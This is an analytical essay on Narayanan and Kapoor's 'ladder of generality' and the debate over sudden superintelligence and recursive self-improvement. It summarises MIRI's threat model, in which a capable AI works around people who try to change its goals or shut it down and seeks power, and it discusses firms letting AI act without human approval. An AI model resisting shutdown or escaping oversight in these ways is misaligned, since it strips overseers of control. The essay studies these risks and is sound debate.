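# Narayanan and Kapoor's ladder of generality and the case against sudden superintelligence

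## What the ladder of generality is and what it was meant to answer

The ladder of generality describes the history of computing as a series of rungs, each a kind of machine or method that lets people apply computers to new tasks with less work per task than the rung below. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set it out in their book *AI Snake Oil* (Princeton University Press, September 2024). They meant it to answer the fear, which many AI researchers take seriously, that AI will one day cross a threshold into full generality, soon improve itself far beyond human ability, and leave people with no control over what follows.

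Princeton Engineering's *‘AI Snake Oil’*, an interview about the book, introduced Narayanan as a professor of computer science who directs the university's Center for Information Technology Policy, and Kapoor as a former Facebook engineer finishing a doctorate. Much of their book concerns AI that does not work as advertised, especially software sold as able to predict how a defendant, patient or student will turn out. They think better of generative AI, which produces text and images. According to the outline in *Start reading the AI Snake Oil book online*, a post in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, chapter 4 traces generative AI back through seven decades of improvements. Chapter 5, which contains the ladder, asks whether advanced AI is an existential threat, meaning a threat of human extinction or of permanent loss of control over humanity's future.

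Narayanan and Kapoor had taken a side well before that. In Matsakis (2023), *The Princeton researchers calling out ‘AI snake oil’*, Narayanan called the case for urgent action on existential risk a "tower of fallacies". He said one of the fallacies was to extrapolate from the growth of AI models, since scaling them up had basically stopped yielding gains. That judgment has not held up. The ladder is a more careful argument because it does not depend on progress stalling.

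### The view the chapter opposes

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, but the book defines it economically, as AI that can perform most or all economically relevant tasks as effectively as any human. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best people at nearly every cognitive task. A fast takeoff is a move from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence in anything from days to a year or two. People who expect one usually expect it to be driven by recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which is then even better at building AI.

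The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied the problem for two decades, holds close to the strongest form of this view. MIRI's *The Problem* states it unusually plainly. That paper appeared in 2025, after the first edition of the book, so the chapter is not a reply to it, but the position is much older.

MIRI starts from the leading AI companies' declared aim of building AI general enough to do anything a person can. It sees no reason for progress to stop at that level and expects superintelligence to follow quickly. Part of its evidence is that, historically, machines have generally become far better than people at the computational tasks they took over, often after only a short time near human level. In the board game Go, programs went within a year from never having won a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest.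 One program, AlphaGo Zero, started with no knowledge of the game, trained without human games, and surpassed every human player in three days.

The rest of the evidence is physical. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. A developer who wants ten times the computing power can sometimes connect ten times as many chips, whereas the width of the birth canal limited the growth of the human brain. And because an AI is digital, it could redesign itself if it were good at programming, with each improvement speeding up the next. The British mathematician I. J. Good called this loop an "intelligence explosion".

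MIRI attributes the risk of losing control to an AI's goals. It argues that an AI that can finish long and difficult projects has to work around whatever blocks its objective, including people who try to change the objective or switch the system off. Power and resources help with almost any objective. MIRI also thinks that developers have no reliable method of giving an AI the goals they intend, and that many of the difficulties do not show up in weaker systems, so developers would have to solve them on "the first critical try". Its research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

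A threshold matters most for that last step. If dangerous systems differ in kind from the ones people already use, experience with current systems is poor preparation for them. But people can learn as they climb if the two are a few rungs apart on the same ladder.

Some people who don't fear AGI also see it as a finish line. In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, predicted that AGI would arrive before the end of the decade and give whichever country got it first a decisive economic and military advantage. The journalist Timothy B. Lee gives this example in Understanding AI's *Six principles for thinking about AI risk* (2024), which quotes chapter 5 at length.

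### The rungs

"We don't think AI can be separated into 'general' and 'not general,'" Narayanan and Kapoor write in a passage that Understanding AI reproduces. They see a gradual increase in generality over the history of AI. The floor of their ladder is special-purpose hardware, and the six rungs above it are programmable computers, stored-program computers, machine learning, deep learning, pretrained models and instruction-tuned models.

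Following one routine task up the ladder helps explain it. Suppose a water company gets thousands of complaint letters and wants to sort them into billing, leaks, water quality and staff conduct.

The ladder starts with machines built for a single purpose, such as the electric tabulators that counted punched cards for the 1890 US census. At this level, the company must supply the machine and do most of the thinking, because a tabulator can't read prose. A clerk has to read each letter and punch its subject into a card, which the machine then counts.

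The general-purpose computer, Narayanan and Kapoor write, "eliminated the need to build a new physical device" for each new task, though each task still needed a program. On some of the earliest electronic computers, people changed the program by resetting switches and replugging cables, which could take days. A stored-program computer keeps its instructions in memory along with its data, so changing jobs means loading different software, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor give it its own rung. The water company now needs a programmer to write rules, such as sending letters that contain "overcharged" to billing and letters that contain "burst" to leaks. These rules fail when a customer complains about an outrageous charge for mending a burst pipe, so the programmer adds an exception, and another the next week. The system can sort complaints only by the rules someone has thought of and written.

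Machine learning removed the need to write rules by hand. Clerks label a few thousand old letters by subject, and a learning algorithm finds which patterns of words go with which label. Narayanan and Kapoor name assembling a dataset and devising a suitable learning algorithm as the two jobs that remained. In practice, the second job often included choosing the algorithm's inputs, such as single words, pairs of words or the length of the letter. Deep learning removed much of that work because it uses neural networks with many layers, which can find useful features in the raw text. Clerks still had to label letters, often more than before.

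Pretrained models also removed most of the labelling. A developer trains one large model on an enormous amount of text, typically to predict the next word, and other people then adapt it to their own purposes. A model that has already learned a good deal of English may need only a few hundred labelled complaints. Instruction tuning trains the model further on examples of requests and good responses, so that it will attempt a task when told what to do. The company can then write an instruction such as "Sort these letters into billing, leaks, water quality and staff conduct."

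The difference is clearest if a manager then wants to know which letters threaten legal action. The programmer has to write a new set of rules, and with machine learning, clerks have to go back through the letters and label them again. At the top of the ladder, someone only has to type another one-sentence instruction.

Developers of a pretrained model still spend vast amounts of computing power on it and employ large numbers of people to write and grade examples. But they do this once, for millions of tasks that they never hear about. The ladder tracks the effort needed for the next task, excluding this initial work.

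### The definition of 2025

Narayanan and Kapoor explain the idea more exactly in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. They write that each step builds on the steps below it, reduces the "programmer effort" needed to get a computer to do a new task, and increases the set of tasks that people can get done with a given amount of effort, whether a programmer's or a user's.

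Each step up the ladder reduces the effort a given task takes, so a person can do a wider range of tasks with the same effort, such as one afternoon's work. Narayanan and Kapoor's caption to their drawing of the ladder says that higher rungs save effort only "for some tasks". A payroll calculation, for example, still needs an ordinary program that gets the sums exactly right, and a request in plain English is no improvement on that.

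The definition doesn't mention intelligence, power over the world, or time. AGI would be the point at which adapting a machine to any new task takes no effort, and Narayanan and Kapoor warn against assuming that the rungs lead there just because effort has been falling. A discontinuity is a jump that the earlier trend gave no reason to expect, and a change can be continuous and still very fast. Somebody could therefore accept every rung and believe that engineers will climb the next four in eighteen months. MIRI's position doesn't need a sharp line at human level either. MIRI expects weak systems to show a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills, and strong ones to land well outside the human range. So the ladder by itself counts against the idea of AGI as a single moment, but much less against a fast takeoff. Narayanan and Kapoor need further premises to argue against that.

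### Methods and their use

The essay explicitly uses the ladder to represent progress in AI methods. This is separate from one of Narayanan and Kapoor's best-known claims, that AI will change the economy slowly, over decades, but the two are easy to confuse. The law professor Paul Ohm, reviewing the book and the later essays for Jotwell in June 2026, confused them when he wrote that Narayanan and Kapoor use the ladder to describe the slow, friction-filled work of turning inventions into products and getting society to adopt them. He is right, though, that chapter 5 contains the later arguments only in "inchoate form".

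The essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute distinguishes invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion. Invention means developing new methods, such as large language models, and innovation means making products with them. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider social process by which use spreads. The water company may have a model that sorts letters on request, but someone still has to scan the post, connect the model to the complaints system, find out how often it is wrong, check what the law allows it to do with customers' data and persuade the staff to rely on the result. Narayanan and Kapoor's own example was the recommender system that picks posts on social media. It runs on increasingly general machine-learning models, but the code around those models, much of it written by hand, could run to about a million lines.

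Narayanan and Kapoor cite the history of electricity as evidence that diffusion is slow. Productivity figures didn't show the gains until nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station, because factory owners first had to reorganize their buildings and workforces around electric power. They also cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, though for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The survey is now more than two years old, and the history of electricity is stronger evidence.

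One of the two claims could be wrong and the other still right. Narayanan and Kapoor say their case for slow impact would hold even if progress in methods sped up without limit. A laboratory could add a rung overnight and hospitals might still take fifteen years to use it. A product could also reach a billion people in a month without showing that anything had crossed a threshold of generality. Narayanan and Kapoor sometimes assert both claims together, as in AI as Normal Technology's *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), where they deny that AGI marks a discontinuity "in the properties or impacts of AI systems". The ladder concerns the properties, and the argument about diffusion concerns the impacts. Together the two claims make up much of the position they call AI as normal technology, which holds that AI is transformative in the way electricity was, and that its effects will spread gradually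 and stay under human control.

### What else the chapter claims

Chapter 5 joins several other claims to the ladder, and most of the weight against a fast takeoff rests on them. Understanding AI arranges them as six principles, but the arrangement is Lee's, and so are some of the arguments. It is Lee, for instance, who suggests that AI development may already be so automated when AGI arrives that AGI will have little left to speed up. The following come from the passages he quotes from the book:

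- Recursive self-improvement is already familiar, because programmers have been automating their own work for decades and AI could not have come this far otherwise.
- Most human knowledge is tacit, that is, know-how that nobody has written down and that people gain by doing things and seeing what happens, so beyond some point AI will have to learn slowly from real dealings with people.
- Human power comes mainly from technology and much less from brains, and there is no reason to expect AI acting alone to be more capable than people who have AI to help them.
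- Defenders get the same tools as attackers, and software that finds security flaws has on balance made computers safer.
- Research on aligning a hypothetical superintelligence can achieve only so much before one exists, so governments should guard against specific dangers, for example by regulating the laboratory supplies that someone would need to make a virus.
- AGI is a serious long-term possibility, but "we're not very high up on the ladder yet", and nobody knows what the next step will be or how many remain.

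## What the history of computing can show about the next step

Narayanan and Kapoor use the history of computing as a guide to the future. In an outline of the book for AI as Normal Technology, they called the long run-up to generative AI "crucial for understanding what to expect in the future". As an argument, the forecast goes like this:

1. Computers have become more general in steps, and each step cut the work that a new task requires.
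2. None of the steps was a threshold beyond which machines suddenly left people behind or escaped their control.
3. So AGI will not be a threshold of that kind either.

The argument's premises are fairly safe, but the step from them to the conclusion is its weak point. Other researchers also treat generality as a matter of degree. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel sort AI agents into levels of generality by the range of tasks they can do. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such schemes, reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticized an earlier scheme for offering only two labels, "narrow" and "general".

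Six steps is a small sample. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has not yet happened in a series of similar trials, gives a one in eight chance that the next step is a threshold and a 36% chance that at least one of the next four is. These figures give a rough idea of how likely a threshold could still be after six steps without one. They should not be read as forecasts, because the rule starts by assuming that every possible frequency of thresholds is equally likely.

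The rule also assumes that the steps are alike, which MIRI would dispute. MIRI worries about AI that can carry out long projects and do AI research, and machines on the early rungs were far from doing either. The history of punched cards and stored programs would therefore look the same whether or not there is a threshold at that level.

MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky used a nuclear reactor to make a similar point in a written debate with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects smoother progress (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). An hour before the first reactor went critical at the University of Chicago, it was already almost critical. If each neutron in a reactor leads on average to 0.9 more, a single neutron starts a chain that averages ten neutrons before dying out. At 0.99 the chain averages a hundred, and above 1 it can grow until something stops it. Adding one more layer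 of the same material can therefore turn a reaction that dies out into one that keeps growing.

Yudkowsky thinks that anyone looking back at a sudden change can find something continuous about it. He says AlphaGo added little to earlier AI technology, yet it broke the trend in how well programs played Go. He also points out that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's "tech" but far less than 10% of the human effect on the environment. Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting for that kind of effect, whereas AI developers are trying to make useful systems and will therefore build moderately useful ones first. Yudkowsky replies that the human case still shows that a small change in design can open up many domains at once.

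He offers these cases as possibilities that the evidence does not exclude, so they weaken the claim that progress must be continuous more than the prediction that it probably will be. That prediction has better support than the ladder. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, from the research project AI Impacts, starts from the fact that large jumps are extremely rare in technology generally, and finds no convincing reason to think one is more likely in AI. AI Impacts still treats the question as open.

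### "AGI is not a milestone"

Narayanan and Kapoor reached the same conclusion by a different argument in "AGI is not a milestone", a 2025 essay for AI as Normal Technology. They write that the Manhattan Project had a real milestone because nobody could mistake a nuclear explosion for anything else, and its effects on the war and on world politics came quickly. They don't expect AGI to be unmistakable or to have such quick effects.

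Narayanan and Kapoor's test case was o3, which OpenAI had just released. The economist Tyler Cowen thought it was AGI, and Ethan Mollick, another prominent commentator, called it a "jagged AGI", while other people saw marginal improvements. Definitions don't settle whether it was AGI. OpenAI's 2018 definition required systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, but Narayanan and Kapoor object that this describes the state of the world as much as a machine. Whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on patients. Definitions based on how a system works inside are hard to check, and those based on test scores favor systems that are good at tests.

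This is a good argument against plans that depend on a company announcing that it has built AGI. It is a weaker argument against thresholds, since a boundary can matter a great deal even if nobody can tell when they have crossed it. Narayanan and Kapoor also allow that they could be wrong about recursive self-improvement. They say it might bring "some discontinuities in impact" and could come well before or well after AGI. In that case, there may be a threshold that no definition of AGI marks.

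Garfinkel (2020), in *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*, separates two hypotheses that people tend to conflate, a sudden emergence of AGI and an explosive aftermath. Past rungs of the ladder are evidence about whether AGI will emerge suddenly, but they are much weaker evidence about the aftermath, because that depends on what AI can do for AI research.

### What "gradual" can mean

People call progress gradual when capability rises without jumps, when it rises slowly over years, or when society changes slowly in response. Any one of these can be true without the other two.

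AI Impacts measures a jump in capability by how many years the same improvement would have taken on the past trend. If a program has been gaining 10 points a year on some test and then gains 50 at once, that is a discontinuity of about five years. But if its yearly gains have been 10, 20 and 40, a gain of 80 the next year is on trend. Timothy B. Lee gives the example of COVID-19 in Understanding AI. In February 2020 only a handful of people seemed to be catching it each day, and by the end of March thousands were, with no jump along the way.

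Tom Davidson's model of AI progress has the same shape. He predicts that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. Lee responds to worries about exponential growth by arguing that AI also needs the right kind of data, and that data about French literature won't help it design rockets. That may be right, but it is a separate premise.

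Definitions of takeoff speed based on calendar time also vary. AI Impacts reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom counted a takeoff as slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if it took months or years, and fast if it took minutes to days. In his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds", Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if world economic output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles.

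A "slow" takeoff in Christiano's sense is still very fast by ordinary standards. World output doubles in about 23 years at 3% annual growth, and doubling in four years takes about 19%. If output doubled between 2030 and 2034 and doubled again by 2035, the takeoff would still count as slow under his definition, though the economy would have quadrupled in five years. Christiano said that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact on the world sooner, because weaker systems will already have changed a great deal by the time the strongest ones arrive. So he can agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that there will be no sudden jump and still expect an upheaval within a few years.

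Economic output is an imperfect sign of AI progress in the laboratory. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* explains that AI that starts as a small part of the economy may have no major effect on total output until it is close to transforming everything. If AI accounts for 1% of output, doubling its contribution adds only 1% to the total. Yudkowsky expects world output to stay on trend until the world abruptly ends. If he is right, Christiano's measure would give no warning.

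The ladder supports only the claim that capability will not jump, and the support is modest. It does not cover dates or diffusion. Even on the claim about capability, Narayanan and Kapoor write in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that sudden improvements in methods "are certainly possible".

### How high up the ladder

Narayanan and Kapoor's remark that "we're not very high up on the ladder yet" is hard to reconcile with their admission that nobody knows how many steps remain. Without knowing the total number of rungs, we can't tell whether the sixth is near the top, as on a seven-rung ladder, or near the bottom, as on a thirty-rung one.

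They could defend the remark by pointing to things that AI still can't do. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* lists several, including continual learning, which would let a system keep learning after its training ends. Narayanan and Kapoor gave an example in 2025. With enough help, a system like o3 might work out how to use a new software library, but the next user would have to give it the same help again.

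Narayanan gave further reasons in *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, July 2026), a lecture to machine-learning researchers. He said there was "still a very long way to go" to humanlike AI and used creativity as his main example. People who are stuck on a problem change how they picture it, sometimes overnight, and come back better able to solve it. Narayanan thinks current systems can't do this. He allowed for exceptions in narrow domains and called his explanations hypotheses that need testing.

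This history shows that AI is not at the top of the ladder, but leaves open how many steps remain. One discovery might supply several missing abilities together, as pretraining did for translation, summarizing and answering questions. But Narayanan and Kapoor warn that what looks like a single step may turn out to be many. For example, learning from a few examples sounds like one problem, but language models already do it within a single conversation for some tasks and not for others, and there may be no single algorithm that does it for every task. The organizers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, who had just acquired programmable machines, hoped that ten men could make significant progress in two months towards what people now call AGI.

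In the lecture, Narayanan agreed that AGI is already here in one economic sense, because today's models could already transform the economy and the remaining barriers, such as regulation and integration with other systems, will come down over decades even if the models stop improving. This also complicates the claim that AI is "not very high up" the ladder, because the book defined AGI economically. The claim is easier to defend if the top of the ladder is humanlike AI, which the lecture treats as a separate goal.

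### New paradigms and the next obstacle

Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) responds to people who say that large language models can never become AGI, and that AGI is too far off to worry about because it needs a new paradigm. He names the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus as sceptics of language models. His argument is directly relevant to whether we should be reassured that the next rung of the ladder is unknown, though he is not replying to *AI Snake Oil*.

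Alexander grants for the sake of argument that AGI needs a new paradigm and asks how long one would take. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long as it already has. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was nine years old, so a comparable advance should take about nine more years. An advance as big as modern deep learning should take about sixteen. He also gives a 25% chance that an advance of either size will come within three to five years.

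Alexander's figures fit a formula: after *T* years have passed, the chance of waiting more than *t* further years is *T*/(*T* + *t*). If *T* is nine, the chance of waiting more than three years is 75%, which leaves a 25% chance of a shorter wait. The rule is very rough. Alexander lists no landmarks between the multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network, in 1967 and modern deep learning in 2010. Someone applying the rule in 2009 would have expected to wait another 42 years.

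After 1967 and 2010, Alexander lists the transformer in 2017, chatbots in 2022 and step-by-step reasoning in 2024. The gaps between these dates are 43, 7, 5 and 2 years. He doesn't make the more dramatic argument that, if the gaps keep shrinking, the next landmark should have arrived by 2026.

This is weak evidence too. There are only four gaps, and the shrinking trend depends mostly on the longest. Alexander's list actually begins with neural networks in the 1950s, which adds an earlier gap of 8 to 17 years, so the gaps grew before they shrank. Another author might have included 1986, when backpropagation, the standard method for training multi-layer networks, became widely known. That would split the 43-year gap into gaps of 19 and 24 years. Recent events may also seem less important later, and a historian in 2060 might combine everything from 2017 to 2024 into one entry. Narayanan and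 Kapoor chose their rungs in hindsight as well, so a trend in the ladder's dates would deserve the same suspicion.

Alexander expects the growing number of researchers to make up for discoveries getting harder. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that more research brings new ideas faster. They cite Johan Chu and James Evans, who analysed over a billion citations in 241 subjects and found that new ideas are less likely to catch on in fields that publish more papers. AI researchers neglected neural networks for decades. This evidence is a reason not to predict progress from the number of researchers alone, but it doesn't show that AI is now stuck.

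The website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* replies more bluntly to the general idea that big obstacles remain. According to its page *But aren't there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?*, if the next advance isn't enough, researchers will simply "turn their attention to the next obstacle". Computers struggled to tell a picture of a cat from a picture of a car until AlexNet in 2012, to beat top Go players until AlphaGo in 2016, and to write fluent text until GPT-3 in 2020. Private investment in AI was also more than twenty times higher in 2025 than in 2012.

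That list includes only obstacles that fell, so it makes obstacles look easy. It leaves out self-driving cars, which took over two decades. Yudkowsky and Soares do admit on their site that nobody knows whether any obstacles remain or how long they would take to overcome. They agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that this is unknown, but disagree about whether that is comforting. Yudkowsky and Soares have the better case here, because if nobody knows how many steps remain, there could be only one.

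### Whether reasoning models and agents are a new rung

Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and agents use tools to carry out tasks with many steps. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 definition, which is based on how much effort new tasks take, at least offers a rough test of whether either is a new rung.

Reasoning models only partly meet this criterion. *Reasoning models beginning with OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 transformed the industry* (2025) reports that at the start of that year models reasoned step by step only when a user asked them to, but that most new models came to do so by default. This saves users from having to ask, but the larger gain was in performance. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* predicted that they would become superhuman at abstract problems with easily checked answers, such as mathematical proofs, well before they could reliably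 operate a computer. Improving greatly at one kind of task does not necessarily make a model more general.

Agents have a stronger claim to being the next step. Interconnects' *Thinking, searching, and acting* treats searching for information and acting on the world as lasting parts of the technology alongside reasoning. Earlier models could use tools, but o3's developers trained it to use them well. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine an improved version that, when asked to play chess, would download and run a chess program without anyone having to write code. Likewise, the water company could ask an agent to look up each customer's account and draft a reply, where it once needed a programmer to connect the systems.

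But somebody may still have to check an agent's replies. Narayanan said in 2026 that an agent could, for the time being, have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working where the stakes are high, and running without supervision. It isn't clear whether the effort in the ladder's definition includes checking for mistakes. If it does, agents may be a new rung for low-stakes tasks such as drafting letters, but not for higher-stakes ones such as paying refunds.

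The definition also sets no threshold for how much effort a method must save, or on what share of tasks, to count as a rung. A fair test would fix a varied set of unfamiliar tasks in advance, give the same people equal time with the old and new methods, including time for checking, and count the tasks they finish to a set standard. Without a test like this, people will identify the next rung only after it has proved important, and they can then count even a very abrupt advance as one more step.

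## Whether self-improving AI would break the pattern

Chapter 5 of *AI Snake Oil* treats recursive self-improvement as something programmers have been doing for decades. The first programmers wrote in binary code, which was slow and error-prone. As Understanding AI explains, they then used computers to make programming easier by building compilers, programs that turn a more readable language such as Fortran or COBOL into binary. Later tools automated other chores, such as setting up a new server, which once took hours and now takes a few clicks. Narayanan and Kapoor see generative AI as another such step, because it turns a programmer's English into code, "albeit imperfectly". Timothy B. Lee adds that Meta used older Llama models to generate some of the training data for Llama 3.1.

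In his July 2026 keynote, published by AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan said that many waves of technology since machine code had each made programmers nearly ten times as productive. The number of software engineers also grew roughly 10,000-fold over the same period, because people found much more code to write.

A compiler is a poor model for a loop that runs by itself, though. An engineer who writes a better compiler can use it to compile its own source code, which produces a faster compiler. Compiling the same source code again just produces the same program, so there is no further gain until a person thinks of another improvement. People had to think of the improvements to all the older tools, whereas the worry about self-improving AI concerns a tool that could think of them too.

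### Who is the slowest part of the process

The fullest reply from people worried about AI risk is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which Scott Alexander wrote in 2025 for the AI Futures Project. The group is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* responds to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, not to their book. Alexander and his colleagues expect a self-improvement loop to begin between 2027 and 2035 and to produce models so capable that Narayanan and Kapoor's estimates of what AI can't do no longer matter. The estimates would no longer apply because they are based on the limits of present systems, which the loop would remove.

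Narayanan and Kapoor write that AI development already relies heavily on AI, and that automation will probably play a gradually larger role, with no single moment when self-improvement arrives. The AI Futures Project agrees, and says that its own model contains no discontinuities. Even so, if AI takes over one research task after another, it may eventually take over the last one.

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 90 spent on coding and running experiments and 10 on people deciding what to try and what the results mean. If AI does the 90 days' work in nine, the project takes 19 days. If AI then becomes ten times faster again, the project takes about 11 days. The people's work is now the slowest part, and speeding up the coding and experiments further can't bring the total below 10 days. If AI learns to do the people's work as well, that limit disappears, and the pace depends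 on whatever is slowest next, such as the supply of chips.

In his keynote, Narayanan says that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's job to begin with, and that the rest is deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result. If he is right, making the coding instantaneous would make the whole job only 1.5 times as fast.

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement by both sides published in Asterisk in November 2025, says that when AI takes over part of AI research, something else becomes the bottleneck, so progress speeds up but not dramatically. *AI 2027* predicts a dramatic speedup once AI can do all of the research. Narayanan and Kapoor expect other obstacles, such as a lack of real-world data, to limit progress even then. The crux is whether people remain the slowest part of the process and, if they don't,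 how slow the next slowest part is.

### A model with one number

As an illustration rather than a forecast, suppose the first doubling of AI capability takes 12 months and each later doubling takes *k* times as long as the one before. Ten doublings would make AI about a thousand times as capable, and the time they take would depend heavily on *k*.

| *k* | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
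|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 14 months | 5 years | about 26 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.7 | 8 months | 15 days | 39 months |

None of the three curves contains a jump, even though the last five doublings take less than six months together with *k* at 0.7.

In the early years, it would be hard to tell which curve applies. After two years, capability would have grown about 3.6-fold with *k* at 1.2, fourfold with *k* at 1 and sixfold with *k* at 0.7. A 10% measurement error could lead someone to confuse the first two, which finish 16 years apart.

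The model assumes that capability can be doubled. The philosophy paper *Against the singularity hypothesis* splits the idea of a singularity into a quantity, a claim that its growth will accelerate, and a claim that this will lead to a discontinuity in human history. The model assumes the quantity, produces accelerating growth whenever *k* is below 1, and leaves out the discontinuity. An AI that becomes a thousand times better at designing AI may not improve as much at other tasks, such as running a hospital.

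If each doubling needs *r* times as much research as the last and makes research *s* times faster, then *k* is *r* divided by *s*. Suppose each doubling needs 40% more research than the last. If it also makes research twice as fast, *k* is 0.7. If it makes research only 17% faster, because people still do the slow part, *k* is 1.2. The same rise in difficulty can lead to a takeoff in about three years or to a quarter of a century of slowing progress, depending on how much research speeds up.

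Harder problems raise *r*, which raises *k*. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives this as the main reason to doubt a runaway loop, since each improvement may require more effort as the AI becomes able to supply more. Scarce computing power keeps *s* low. Ten thousand automated researchers can produce ideas much faster than one, but they can't test them ten thousand times faster if they all share the same chips.

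Slow experiments have the same effect. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* points out that self-driving cars took so long partly because each generation of software needed data from field trials of the one before. The AI Futures Project replies that a teenager can learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, so the decades that cars needed reflect how inefficiently today's AI learns from data. If AI research makes AI learn more from less data, *k* goes down. The comparison leaves out the teenager's sixteen years of practice at seeing and moving around, but it does show that learning to drive doesn't have to take twenty years of road data.

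Learning efficiently doesn't help when the experiment is slow. Narayanan's example is medicine, where clinical trials often need thousands of people and take 10 to 15 years. A better analyst might need fewer patients but would still have to wait for a side effect that takes five years to appear. Most experiments in AI research, however, run on computers, and the companies conducting them face little regulation and know better than anyone how to use AI. Bottlenecks outside the laboratory are therefore a better reason to doubt that AI will soon cure cancer than to doubt that it will soon become much better at AI research.

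*k* may also change over time. *An AI skeptic's case for recursive self-improvement*, a 2026 LessWrong post, accepts that AI will speed up AI research in the short term and doubts only that an explosion will follow. In the model, that could mean that *k* starts at 0.7 and later rises to 1.2. Ten doublings take almost 16 years if *k* rises after the second, but just under five years if it rises after the fifth, so a bottleneck that appears late does little to slow progress.

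The philosopher Dan Williams reaches a similar view in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026). He doubts that superintelligence is imminent, but he thinks the best sceptical arguments show at most that self-improvement will be slower, and its results more uneven, than believers expect. He knows of no conclusive argument against the believers, and nobody has a good enough estimate of *k* to make one.

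### People with AI against AI alone

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that human power comes mainly from technology, and their argument would apply even if self-improvement produced very advanced AI. They write that prehistoric people were "only slightly more capable at shaping the environment than animals were". Human power has grown enormously since then, although human brains have changed very little. AI is also technology, so people who use it should be able to do whatever it can do alone. In the keynote, Narayanan imagined that a visitor from the ancient past would find people today superintelligent because of their learning and tools.

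The history supports only part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. Human brains hardly changed over the past 50,000 years, so they can't explain why human power grew in that time, but they may well explain why people developed technology and chimpanzees didn't. AI would change the level of intelligence available, which stayed nearly constant throughout the history they describe. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to their essay, makes much the same objection when it asks how people developed technology in the first place, if not through intelligence.

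According to that reply, the comparison is also true more or less "by construction". If the contest is between AI and people with AI, every improvement in AI also helps the people. A person can always match an AI by accepting all its suggestions, but someone who only accepts suggestions isn't in control.

Suppose the water company's agent now decides on refunds, and a clerk checks each decision. At first the clerk overturns one in ten and is usually right. The agent improves until it is right more often than the clerk when they disagree. From then on, the company makes fewer mistakes and saves the clerk's salary if it drops the check.

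This has already happened in chess. After Garry Kasparov lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, he promoted "centaur" chess, in which a person and a computer play as a team, and he argued until at least 2017 that such teams beat the strongest computers. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the human partner was no longer useful by about 2013. By that estimate, people could still help for about 16 years after the best human player lost to a computer.

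Narayanan and Kapoor accept the chess case but think it is unusual because chess rewards fast calculation and few important tasks do. For example, they expect AI to gain no meaningful advantage over trained people at forecasting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests. Much of the error in forecasting comes from chance, and they think good teams with simple tools are already close to the limit. The AI Futures Project objects that anyone who placed the limit at the best current performance would have named professional pundits in 1980 and individual "superforecasters" in 2010, and would have been wrong both times.

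Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) answered in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that better data and tools, including AI, improve people's forecasts as well as AI's. That is a fair reply about elections, but it doesn't cover protein structure. *AI is Not Normal Technology* reports that human methods there had stalled at about 40% accuracy before DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90%. An AI could also be better than people at AI research or at breaking into computers without being better at forecasting elections.

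Even where people still add something, they may choose to let AI act without them. An AI that doesn't wait for approval acts faster than one that does, so companies and armies face pressure to stop requiring approval once their rivals have. The AI Futures Project argues that the boldest users will set the pace of adoption, while Narayanan and Kapoor look mainly at cautious ones such as hospitals. *Is "AI as normal technology" a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an interview in which Narayanan seemed to foresee chief executives leaving most or all of their big decisions to AI.

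Narayanan answered in the keynote that people shouldn't let it go that far. He said a world in which AI owns and runs companies would be "already dystopian", whether or not the AI had good goals, because it would harm human dignity and democratic government. He thinks preventing this will take policy and politics, and may not succeed. In the joint statement, he, Kapoor and the *AI 2027* authors all opposed giving current AI autonomous control of critical systems, including nuclear weapons, data centers and technology companies. The *AI 2027* authors thought it might make sense to hand over important decisions later, after rigorous proof that the AI was safe.

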